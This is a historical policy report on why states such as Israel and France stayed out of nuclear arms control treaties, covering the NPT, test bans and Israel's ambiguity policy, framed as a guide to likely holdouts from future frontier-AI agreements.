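# Why technologically ambitious middle powers stay outside arms control regimes, and what this predicts for agreements on frontier AI

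## The treaties, the states that stayed out, and what each was asked to give up

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, test, hold or sell. Almost every state now belongs to the best-known arms control agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), but a few technically capable states joined late or never joined. France joined only in 1992, and India and Israel have never joined. West Germany and Japan signed early but took more than five years to ratify. Their governments had different reasons, which matter again because any international limit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would eventually have to win over similar states that can build a great deal themselves but cannot match the two leading powers.

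### How states join a regime, and how they stay out

An arms control regime is usually a treaty and the bodies that support it. For nuclear weapons, these include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in Vienna in 1957. Its inspectors apply safeguards, visiting facilities and auditing nuclear material to check that nobody has diverted it to weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates its members' export controls, but it is a voluntary body with no binding legal status, according to thotharis's *5-Minute Explainer* (2026). A state can accept some parts of a regime without the others. In the 1960s the United States and Britain began to sell power reactors only to buyers who accepted IAEA safeguards on them, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons* (2026). A state could therefore have inspectors at an imported reactor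 but not at one it had built itself.

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. Under the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a state that signs shows its willingness to continue the process and must refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It consents to the treaty's obligations only when it ratifies, after the government has had time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

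States can stay out of a treaty in several ways. A government can boycott the talks, as France did from 1962, leaving its seat empty at the Geneva disarmament negotiations. It can negotiate and then refuse to sign, as India did with the NPT. It can sign but not ratify, as Israel has done with the 1996 test ban treaty. Or it can stay outside and promise to behave as a member would, as France did with the NPT in 1968. In this report, a holdout is any state that could join an agreement but refuses, delays, or signs without ratifying. Partial adherence means following some of a regime's rules, or joining some of its bodies, without joining the central treaty.

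Votes at the United Nations are a poor guide to which states will join a treaty. The General Assembly endorsed the NPT text in 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. In the roll call that the IAEA reprinted alongside the treaty, Israel and South Africa voted in favour, but Israel never joined and South Africa joined only 23 years later. France, India, Argentina and Brazil abstained, and all except India are now members.

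### The bargain of 1968

In the mid-1960s many informed people expected the number of nuclear-armed states to grow. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists eleven other countries that commentators thought had the technical ability to follow within ten years: Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, India, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a treaty to prevent this. Washington feared that a nuclear-armed ally might drag it into a war it could not control, and Moscow had realised that several nuclear states could soon lie along its borders.

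The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has secretly built a nuclear device or tested one since.

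Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear states make their own. Under Article II, non-nuclear members promise not to receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", a phrase that also rules out nuclear explosives for mining or digging canals. Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, which covers far more than inspecting imported reactors one at a time. The nuclear-weapon states accept no such duty at home, but all members promise to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards.

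Articles IV and VI set out what the non-nuclear members get in return. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and assigns no body to judge whether parties have complied.

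Critics call the NPT a two-class treaty, one that gives some members a permanent right it denies to the others. The text grants no state a permanent right to keep nuclear weapons, and Article VI commits members to pursue negotiations on disarmament, but the two classes are very hard to change. Article VIII gives each nuclear-weapon state a veto over amendments, so a sixth state could join them only if all five agreed. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Under Article X, a member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests"; North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003.

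### Two bans on testing

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 came first, required less of its members and applied the same rule to all of them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tried to negotiate a complete ban but could not agree on how intrusive the inspections should be. They settled for a ban on nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and went on testing underground.

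The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions. The Geneva conference that negotiated it required consensus and had not reached it when talks ended in August 1996, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September (*30 years later*, 2026, by IPPNW, the physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons). The treaty can enter into force only once 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that prepares for the treaty's entry into force, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in July 2026. Nine of the 44 states had not ratified the treaty: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed it either.

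Three of those nine are great powers, so middle powers are not the only states that hold out. The US Senate refused its consent in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, though as a signatory it must still respect the treaty's purpose, according to the Arms Control Association. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in late 2025 both governments threatened to resume testing. Even so, the CTBTO counts ten occasions on which states have tested since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. Some of that restraint predates the treaty, since the United States stopped testing in 1992, but much of the compliance has evidently come from states with no full legal duty to comply.

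India and Israel joined the 1963 partial test ban, but France refused to. France later ratified the 1996 comprehensive ban, which India has not signed and Israel has not ratified. None of the three rejects arms control as such, so an explanation has to start with what each treaty would have required of them at the time.

### The NPT in 2026

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 parties to the NPT. That figure seems to include North Korea, since the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Membership* (2015) counted 190 without it. India, Israel and Pakistan remain outside the treaty, as does South Sudan, which became independent in 2011.

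Members meet every five years to review the treaty, and the latest conference closed in New York on 22 May 2026 with no agreed document. It was the third consecutive failure, which had never happened before (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). The last obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Arms Control Today (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*) that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Earlier revisions had already weakened the nuclear-weapon states' commitments. The first draft affirmed that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of weapons, but that principle was gone by the fourth revision, according to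 the United Nations record.

A failed conference changes no legal obligation, but an Iranian withdrawal from the NPT would be more serious. Members of Iran's parliament were debating withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The head of the parliament's national security committee said on 23 November that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leadership decided on it, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета (2026).

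### Which states count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that definitions variously use military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies, and what governments call themselves. These criteria identify different states. For AI, Schwab and colleagues define a middle power more narrowly, as one that hosts no developer of frontier models but has some influence over how others use and regulate them. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though with less computing power than the study's threshold for frontier models.

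Because this comparison runs from the 1960s to the present, it works better to define a middle power more loosely, as a state with real technical and diplomatic weight that cannot match the two leading powers of its time. France is an awkward case because it has a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council, and by formal rank it is a great power. But in population, industry and weapons it was never near the United States or the Soviet Union, and French governments framed much of their nuclear policy around that gap. The drawback of including France is that its behaviour may be a poor guide to what a weaker state could get away with, since nobody could coerce it as Washington could coerce South Korea.

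### What membership would have cost

Most dates in the table come from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026). France's is the deposit date given in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1993), and Argentina's comes from the Center's 2015 list, which differs from the 2026 one by a week. The last column is a judgement based on the treaty's terms and on what each state was doing or planning while it stayed out.

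| State | Joined the NPT | What joining would have cost |
|---|---|---|
| France | Acceded 3 August 1992 | No weapons; safeguards as a condition of its nuclear exports, and a promise to negotiate on disarmament |
| India | Never | The freedom to build any nuclear explosive, and inspection of all civil nuclear work, beside a nuclear-armed China |
| Israel | Never | A weapons capability it had only just acquired, and inspection of the Dimona reactor |
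| West Germany | Signed 28 November 1969, ratified 2 May 1975 | What remained of a weapons option, and IAEA checks on an exporting industry that European inspectors already covered |
| Japan | Signed 3 February 1970, ratified 8 June 1976 | The option of a weapon, and inspection of a growing civil fuel industry |
| South Korea | Signed 1 July 1968, ratified 23 April 1975 | A weapons option that its government was exploring in secret in the early 1970s |
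| South Africa | Acceded 10 July 1991 | Secrecy around its uranium enrichment; by the 1980s also a small arsenal, which it dismantled before joining |
| Argentina | Acceded 10 February 1995 | The right it claimed to peaceful nuclear explosions, and inspection of enrichment work it had developed itself |
| Brazil | Acceded 18 September 1998 | The same claimed right, and inspection of enrichment work under naval control |

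The Non-Proliferation Treaty would have required very different things of France, India and Israel. France had tested a weapon seven years before the treaty's 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states, so it would have kept every warhead. It objected because of its doctrine of national autonomy. India had not tested by the cut-off, so as a member it could never have built a weapon, while China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962, kept its own. Indian governments objected to that inequality. Israel, on most accounts, had built its first crude devices by the middle of 1967. It had not openly tested one, so the treaty would have classed it as non-nuclear and required it to give them up. Israel reached a private understanding with Washington instead.

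Because the table lists holdouts, it makes refusal look more common than it was. In the mid-1960s, commentators thought eleven states and territories could build a bomb within a decade. Nine of them had ratified the NPT by March 1977, with Switzerland the last to do so, and only India and Israel had not. Three of the longest holdouts in the table, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, were not among the eleven.

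Why a state refuses the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a separate question from why it builds a bomb. France already had the bomb and could have kept it as a member, so its reasons for building one cannot explain why it stayed out for 24 years. West Germany and Japan had no bomb programme to protect and still hesitated for years. Iraq ratified in 1969 and Libya in 1975, and both later pursued weapons in secret while they were members.

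With Israel and India, it is harder to separate wanting a bomb from resenting the treaty's terms, because membership would have forbidden the weapon itself. Either motive would have kept a government out. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what the government would have done had the treaty let it keep its weapons. France refused to join even on those terms, but India was never offered them.

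## An unmet threat: Israel and the treaty it could not join openly

Nobody offered Israel an NPT that let it keep its weapons either, but there is a good record of what its leaders said in private. The United States questioned Israel about its nuclear programme through most of the 1960s. Many of the American papers are now public, thanks in large part to the historians Avner Cohen and William Burr and to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. The Israeli record is much thinner.

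### Why a threatened state loses most by joining

A treaty like the NPT sets what each state may have according to what it had on a certain date. Most states gave up little by joining in 1968, because they had no nuclear weapons and no prospect of getting them. A government that feared for its country's survival gave up more, especially if no ally had promised to fight for it, since it then had nothing to put in the weapon's place. A government a few months from a bomb also gave up more than one ten years away, because it had already paid for most of the work. A state that felt threatened, had no ally's promise of defense, and was close to a bomb would likely refuse to join or, if an open refusal would lose it a patron's support, avoid giving an answer.

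Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, made almost this argument in a letter of 30 June 1968 to US Secretary of State Dean Rusk, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* (1968). Eban wrote that Israel's neighbours wanted to destroy it and that the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, was arming them. Israel had learned from the crisis before the 1967 Six-Day War that it could not "realistically count on external military aid". Yet the United States wanted Israel to commit for at least twenty-five years, the treaty's original term.

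Eban also doubted that Israel would gain much by joining. The treaty could not guarantee that Israel's neighbours would never get nuclear weapons, particularly while some nuclear powers stayed outside it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had made a declaration at the Security Council to reassure states that gave up the bomb. Eban objected that it bound nobody, that one of the three was openly hostile to Israel, and that the veto still applied. He also complained of bias in the IAEA.

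A government that wanted the bomb for other reasons might have sent the same letter. Eban also called Israel "a non-nuclear power in the military sense", which was probably untrue by then. Israel's conduct over the preceding decade is better evidence of its motives.

### Dimona and the American visits

In 1958, Israel secretly began building its reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. According to *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (Egypt Independent, 2026, reprinted from CNN), American diplomats noticed the site from a helicopter in early 1960, and their Israeli escort told them it was a textile factory. The US government identified the reactor that December. American scientists toured it in 1961 and 1962, and Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* describes those visits as stage-managed.

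In the spring of 1963 President Kennedy asked Israel to allow two visits a year to its reactor. American officials had worked out that Israel could maximise its output of weapons-grade plutonium by unloading the fuel every six months, so an annual visit might miss a whole cycle. The prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, did not refuse, but his reply was about the military union that Egypt, Syria and Iraq had just proclaimed. He warned of "another Holocaust" and asked for an American security guarantee. Kennedy declined because such a clear sign of favour would damage relations with the Arab states, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The previous December he had told Golda Meir, then foreign minister, that the United States would support Israel if it were invaded, but he would not make this a formal commitment.

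This was the closest the two governments came to exchanging a security guarantee for Israel forgoing the bomb, but they never discussed terms. Ben-Gurion may not have been making an offer. The Archive's editors think it is unclear whether he really saw the Arab union as a threat to Israel's existence, and he had an obvious interest in changing the subject from Dimona, where construction had begun five years earlier.

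Kennedy then warned in a letter that the US commitment to Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver it, so it went to his successor, Levi Eshkol, who took more than six weeks to agree in principle to regular visits. American scientists visited once a year from 1964 to 1969, half as often as Kennedy had wanted. In 1964 and 1965 they found no sign of weapons work, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception*. They never found the underground plutonium plant. Israeli officials walled off its lift before the inspectors came, according to a 2024 Israeli documentary cited by Egypt Independent. Kennedy's threat had won some access to Dimona, but not enough to stop the programme.

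President Johnson wanted to reassure Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, by sharing the inspectors' findings. Eshkol objected because he preferred to keep Nasser guessing. In November 1966 Israel told the American embassy that uncertainty was the best way to prevent an Egyptian arms build-up, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. Safeguards are meant to remove this kind of uncertainty, so full inspection under the NPT would have weakened Israel's deterrence even before it had a finished weapon.

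### The Phantom sale and the word "introduce"

By the autumn of 1968 the United States had a stronger bargaining position, because Israel wanted to buy fifty F-4 Phantom fighter-bombers. The NPT had been open for signature since July. *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* (Barbour, 1968), sent by the American ambassador, reported that Eshkol had asked Washington to keep the sale separate from the treaty. Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defense who handled the sale, linked them anyway. His draft agreement would have required Israel to give up strategic missiles and nuclear weapons, admit inspectors, and sign and ratify the NPT. When Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, asked whether Israel would get no Phantoms without these conditions, Warnke answered, "That would be my recommendation," according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for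 their second session.

Rabin read out a prepared refusal at the third session, saying Israel had not come "to mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel, not even for 50 Phantoms", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session. He also objected to the word "inspect", saying the Americans who went to Dimona were visitors and therefore guests. Warnke offered to change the word, but he wanted the visits to cover missile sites too.

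Warnke and Rabin also disagreed about Israel's pledge, dating from 1965, not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Warnke took "introduce" to mean having the weapons physically present, while Rabin argued that a state introduced them only by testing them and declaring them publicly. Warnke said years later that this was when he realised Israel already had the bomb (Cohen and Burr, 2006, *Israel crosses the threshold*). Johnson told Warnke to stop pressing the point (Burr and Cohen, 2014), and the sale went ahead without any promise to join the NPT. Warnke wrote in his closing letter that the United States would count "physical possession and control" as introduction, but Israel kept its own definition.

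### The understanding of September 1969

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 with little enthusiasm for the NPT. He decided to ratify it, but in February the White House forbade officials to plan any pressure on other countries to join, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). The Pentagon and much of the State Department still wanted to press Israel, though State preferred to start with persuasion. In April Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a secret review of the options.

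At a June meeting of that review, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard suggested that if Israel signed the NPT and promised not to deploy weapons, the United States "could live with a secret research and development program". Kissinger thought Israel might accept the argument that the treaty had enough loopholes for its research to continue. He wanted the signature mainly for its public effect and admitted that Israel could go on making warheads in secret, according to Ynetnews. American officials were thus considering letting Israel join on terms much weaker than the treaty's text. They do not seem to have put it to Israel in those terms. When Packard and Elliot Richardson, the State Department's second-ranking official, met Rabin on 29 July, they asked for a signature, a promise not to possess nuclear weapons and a three-year halt to the Jericho missile. Rabin answered none of these requests.

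Packard had wanted to make delivery of the Phantoms depend on Israel's answers. He warned that without pressure, the United States would join "a conspiracy with Israel". But Nixon was "leery" of using the aircraft this way, and Rabin could wait without much risk.

Nixon and Meir, who was now prime minister, met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. No record of the conversation has surfaced in either country, so every account is inferred from later papers. The best clue is a memo in which Kissinger reminded Nixon that he had asked Meir for "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and no test programme. These terms matched the definition Rabin had given the year before. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably admitted that Israel had a weapons capability, but they present this as informed speculation.

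Rabin gave his answers in October. Israel would not "become a nuclear power", would not deploy strategic missiles before 1972, and would leave the NPT to the next government. Kissinger asked how a state could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons. Rabin said only that Israel preferred its own wording. Israel formally defined "introduction" of nuclear weapons as the change from a non-nuclear-weapon country into a nuclear-weapon one. This definition used the NPT's distinction between the two kinds of state but left out the treaty's ban on making a device. Kissinger told Nixon that the formula gave them a reason, on the record, for "standing down". On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". The White House also ended the visits to Dimona, without telling the officials still trying to arrange the next one.

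Secrecy was enough for Washington because Kissinger thought public knowledge of an Israeli bomb was almost as dangerous as the bomb itself. If the bomb became known, Moscow might respond with a nuclear guarantee for the Arab states. According to History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*, he also warned in July 1969 that Israel was more likely than almost any other country to use the weapons because its people's survival was "genuinely threatened".

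### Ambiguity and partial adherence

The result was a policy of ambiguity, under which Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. This policy gave Israel much of what NPT membership would have, without restricting its work at Dimona. It satisfied Washington and gave Arab governments less reason to build their own bombs. In return, Israel gave up testing and openly displaying its weapons, and it kept to that restraint even in the worst days of the 1973 war. The United States shielded Israel at NPT review conferences. In 1975 the State Department would not confirm to Congress that Israel had the bomb, although the CIA believed it did.

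Israel's record on other agreements fits the same pattern. It has belonged to the IAEA since 1957 and accepts safeguards at Soreq, a small research reactor supplied by the United States, but not at Dimona. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and the CTBT in 1996 but has ratified neither, though it hosts monitoring stations for the test ban. Its export laws follow the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar body for missiles, though Israel belongs to neither. These commitments constrain Israel little. It gave up almost nothing by signing the test ban, for example, because it had already promised Washington not to test.

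Officially, Israel also supports a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, but it says that a durable peace, in which all its neighbours recognise Israel, must come first. It wants the states of the region to negotiate the terms directly, to cover chemical and biological weapons and missiles as well, and to inspect one another instead of relying on the IAEA. Egypt and Iran first proposed a zone in 1974. Egypt argues that peace will not come while one state has a nuclear monopoly, so Israel should first join the NPT and open Dimona to inspection. In 1995, this dispute helped end the region's only sustained arms control talks. The United Nations has held a conference on the zone almost every year since 2019, and Israel has not attended.

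Israel's conditions are consistent with Eban's letter, but they postpone disarmament until after a settlement that nobody expects soon. Israel's position has also helped to produce another holdout, because Egypt has refused to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention or ratify the CTBT while Israel stays outside the NPT.

### Israel's position in 2026

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists estimated in November 2026 that Israel has about 90 warheads, the same figure as in 2021. They also noted new construction at Dimona but could not establish its purpose.

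The pressure on Israel's policy of nuclear ambiguity comes mostly from Washington. The United States and Israel have been at war with Iran in 2026, partly to keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. In May, thirty Democratic members of Congress, led by Joaquin Castro, asked the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, for more openness about Israel's arsenal. Castro argues that it is reckless to fight beside an ally without knowing when it would use nuclear weapons. On whether Israel has such weapons, Rubio told a hearing in June that "most of the world assesses that they do", perhaps the frankest public statement by any American diplomat. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, defends ambiguity because an Israeli announcement might push other states in the region towards weapons, a concern close to Kissinger's in 1969.

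A few Israeli strategists also want a change, but to deter Iran more effectively. A June essay from the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, calls for "selective nuclear disclosure". None of this moves Israel towards the treaty. In September the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, Moshe Edri, told the IAEA's annual conference that Israel would act again against threats to its existence if necessary, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израиль на конференции МАГАТЭ* (2026). Press TV's *Iran* (2026) reported that Iran calls Israel's refusal to join a threat to the whole regime.

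### Threatened states that joined

Many states that felt threatened, some of them by Israel, joined the NPT anyway. By the spring of 1969 every Arab state except Algeria and Saudi Arabia had signed, according to an American memo quoted by Israel National News. Egypt did not ratify until 1981, but it did so despite having long suspected that Israel had the bomb. So danger alone does not keep a state out. The Arab states gave up little by signing, however, because they were far from having a weapon of their own. Their membership also weakened Israel's reasons to join, since Israel got much of the treaty's benefit without accepting its limits. Israel used force against members whose promises it did not trust, attacking Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007, and Iran in 2025 and 2026.

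West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are closer comparisons, because each faced a dangerous neighbour and could probably have built a bomb. All four had American defence treaties, and all four joined the NPT. The treaties do seem to have mattered, but they were not decisive. West Germany and Japan took years to ratify the NPT, and Taiwan worked towards a weapon while it was a member. The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection, so these cases cannot show whether the four governments felt safe enough to join or too dependent to refuse. Israel had no defence treaty, but it depended on American aircraft, and Nixon chose not to use that dependence as leverage. Fear explains why Israel wanted to stay out of the NPT, and Nixon's choice helps explain why it could do so with so few consequences.

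The security explanation is weaker for the decades since. Israel made peace with Egypt in 1979 and with Jordan in 1994, and American forces have now fought beside it, yet it is no closer to joining the treaty. South Africa gave up its weapons when the threats around it receded, though its political system was changing at the same time. Iran's programme explains some of Israel's continued refusal. But joining now would also mean dismantling an arsenal, which is harder than giving up the option to build one, and no American president since Nixon has imposed serious consequences on Israel for refusing.

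Prestige explains very little here. A government that wanted the status of a nuclear power would have tested a bomb or announced one, and Israel promised to do neither. Eban called Israel's technological capacity "a potent element" in its international position, but Israel could have had that capacity whether or not it joined the treaty. Unlike West Germany, Israel had no nuclear export industry to protect from inspectors. Rabin's protest about sovereignty is harder to dismiss. Yet Israel let American scientists into Dimona for six years and accepted limits on testing and disclosure to keep its American supplier. French governments in the same years were trying to escape that kind of dependence.

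## Autonomy doctrine: France from 1958 to 1998

French leaders wanted to end their dependence on the United States because they had seen what an ally could withhold. By the time Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, they had already begun to form an autonomy doctrine, a standing policy that no foreign state may hold a veto over the nation's vital capabilities. De Gaulle and his successors applied it to arms control so broadly that they refused some agreements that would have required France to give up almost nothing.

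### How the doctrine formed

The McMahon Act of 1946 forbade the American government to help other countries build nuclear weapons. Britain won an exception in the late 1950s. France never got one on that scale, even after it tested its own bomb in February 1960. Soutou (2011), in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*, thinks French resentment at this unequal treatment contributed to France's refusal to sign the 1963 test ban and the NPT.

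France also faced nuclear restrictions within Europe. The treaty for a European Defence Community, signed in 1952, would have limited each member to 500 grams of plutonium a year, when a bomb takes five to ten kilograms. The limit would have kept West Germany from building a bomb, but European treaties gave all members equal rights, so it had to apply to France too. Also in 1952, the French parliament voted for reactors that would make more than fifty kilograms a year. Parliament rejected the defence treaty in August 1954, and Soutou considers the plutonium limit one of the essential reasons, though the least known. When the treaty's six signatories later created Euratom, their atomic energy community, French negotiators obtained an exemption for military material.

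In late 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union made threats, the United States refused to support the pound, and Britain halted the operation, which left France little choice but to stop too. French leaders concluded that the Atlantic alliance would not protect them when Washington disagreed with their aims. A few days before the attack, they had agreed to help Israel build a reactor and a plutonium plant, which became Dimona. Soutou describes this help as given in return for Israel's part in the plan.

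At Nassau in December 1962, President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines. In return Britain assigned the force to NATO, except when its supreme national interests were at stake. Kennedy offered France similar terms, and de Gaulle turned them down the next month. France had neither the submarines nor the warheads to use Polaris, and he would not put a French force under allied command. France had tested a bomb almost three years before Nassau, so the offer cannot be why it built one, but Nassau confirmed that American help came with conditions.

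France drew a broad lesson from this history, that nobody else should have any say in the matter, rather than the narrow one that it needed its own supply of whatever its ally refused. Soutou writes that for leaders still haunted by the defeat of 1940, possessing nuclear weapons became a synonym for national independence. A rule against any foreign say saves a government from weighing each agreement on its merits, and it warns allies that pressure will probably fail. The drawback is that officials will also apply the rule to treaties that take nothing away from their country, because they object to outsiders having any say at all.

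The doctrine allowed France to accept foreign help. In 1967 Sir William Cook, who helped create the British hydrogen bomb, gave the French a technical hint that revived their own stalled project. From 1970 American experts advised on making French warheads safer, smaller and better hardened against missile defences, mostly by indicating which of the options France was already studying looked most promising. France could accept this help because it gave neither Britain nor the United States a veto over French weapons.

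### Refusing the partial test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 would have seriously constrained France's nuclear weapons programme, and even a government with no autonomy doctrine would probably have refused to sign it. France had tested only underground since late 1961, in the Algerian Sahara, so it could have complied for a while. But Algeria was now independent, France was due to give up its test sites there, and it did not yet have a hydrogen bomb. The treaty would have forbidden the atmospheric tests that France carried out in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. There were 46 of these, according to CEA's *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026), an official history by the atomic energy commission that designs French warheads.

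From 1975 France tested only underground, which the treaty allowed, but it did not join. Cabanel (1992), in *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération*, a report to the French Senate, suggested that France might now join, but it never has. The treaty commits its members to the goal of ending underground tests, so joining could have put some pressure on the French programme, though the treaty had not stopped the original members from testing. The doctrine would explain why France stayed out after 1975, but so would inertia, since by then few governments were pressing it to join.

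France also stayed out of the 1971 treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed. Cabanel quotes the jurist Georges Fischer as saying that the treaty banned a weapons system nobody had ever deployed. But France did accept other arms control treaties. It signed the 1967 Outer Space Treaty the year it opened for signature, although Washington and Moscow had largely settled the terms between themselves. It had ratified the Antarctic Treaty in 1960, and it later joined both protocols to the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone. The doctrine made France likely to refuse a treaty, especially one that affected its own nuclear weapons, but it still joined some.

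### The empty chair and the notes of 1968

France boycotted the Geneva talks, which the United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired. It told its allies that it would not sign the NPT and would not object if they did. The French ambassador added that France would not accept IAEA safeguards on its own facilities, though the NPT did not require it to, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 69-70 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023), which summarises an American telegram. France took up its seat in 1979, after a reform replaced the two permanent chairmen with a rotating chair. The timing suggests that French governments had objected to who ran the talks as well as to their subject.

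On 3 April 1968, shortly before the General Assembly took up the non-proliferation treaty, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs completed *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), an eighteen-page analysis for French embassies. Most of it is a history of the negotiations, and the French position comes at the end. The ministry objected mainly that the Americans and Soviets were working together to consolidate the world balance "under their dual control". It thought the treaty was no real measure of disarmament and would "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States". The ministry agreed that the spread of nuclear weapons was undesirable, but it did not believe that the existing balance could guarantee peace. It held that peace required nuclear disarmament, which only the states that had the weapons could agree to. It also held that other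 governments should decide for themselves whether to sign, since their own defence was at stake.

France's complaint of discrimination is odd, because the draft treaty put it among the five privileged states. The ministry may have sincerely objected to a world run by two powers, but it also knew that the argument was popular. A second note by the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (July 1968), reported that many non-nuclear delegations approved of some French arguments "without daring to express them themselves".

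The Wilson Center, which published the translation of the April note, adds in its summary that the treaty would deepen West Germany's dependence on France. The ministry wrote only that the Soviet Union's main aim was to make West Germany give up the bomb for good. French officials may well have seen an advantage for France in that, but the note does not mention one.

In March, French diplomats discussed how France could wreck the treaty by vetoing the Security Council resolution meant to reassure states that gave up nuclear weapons. The ministry's lawyers disliked the resolution but did not recommend a veto, and another official warned against defeating a project whose aim most non-nuclear states supported. France abstained on the resolution and did not try to wreck the treaty.

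On 12 June 1968 the French delegate, Armand Bérard, told the General Assembly that France would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered nuclear disarmament the real issue. But France did not want nuclear weapons to spread, and it would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it". According to the July note, the nuclear powers were satisfied with this. France had accepted the treaty's rules of conduct but refused any obligation to other states to keep them. It remained the judge of its own compliance, and it judged leniently when it sold reactors and reprocessing plants in the 1970s.

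### What France would have lost by signing the NPT

The best evidence of what France stood to lose is a memorandum that Francis Perrin, the high commissioner for atomic energy, sent to the foreign minister in February 1967. In *French foreign policy in terms of atomic armaments*, Perrin (1967) wrote that the government had already decided not to sign the treaty "for reasons of general policy", and he described the consequences for the nuclear industry. If France signed, it would gain undisputed recognition as a nuclear power, although its bombs were still weak and a hydrogen bomb was several years off. It would face no inspections, and Canada and other suppliers would no longer have a reason to demand controls on the uranium they sold to France. Outside the treaty, France might have trouble buying plutonium for Phénix, its prototype breeder reactor, which needed about a ton in 1970 and 1971.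 Perrin expected a severe plutonium shortage until 1974.

The prospect of losing a capability therefore cannot explain why France refused the NPT, though it explains the 1963 refusal well. The government's own expert had told it that signing would make French nuclear work easier. Perrin asked for a public promise not to give nuclear weapons to other countries or help them build any, much like the one Bérard made the following year. He did not urge the minister to reverse the decision.

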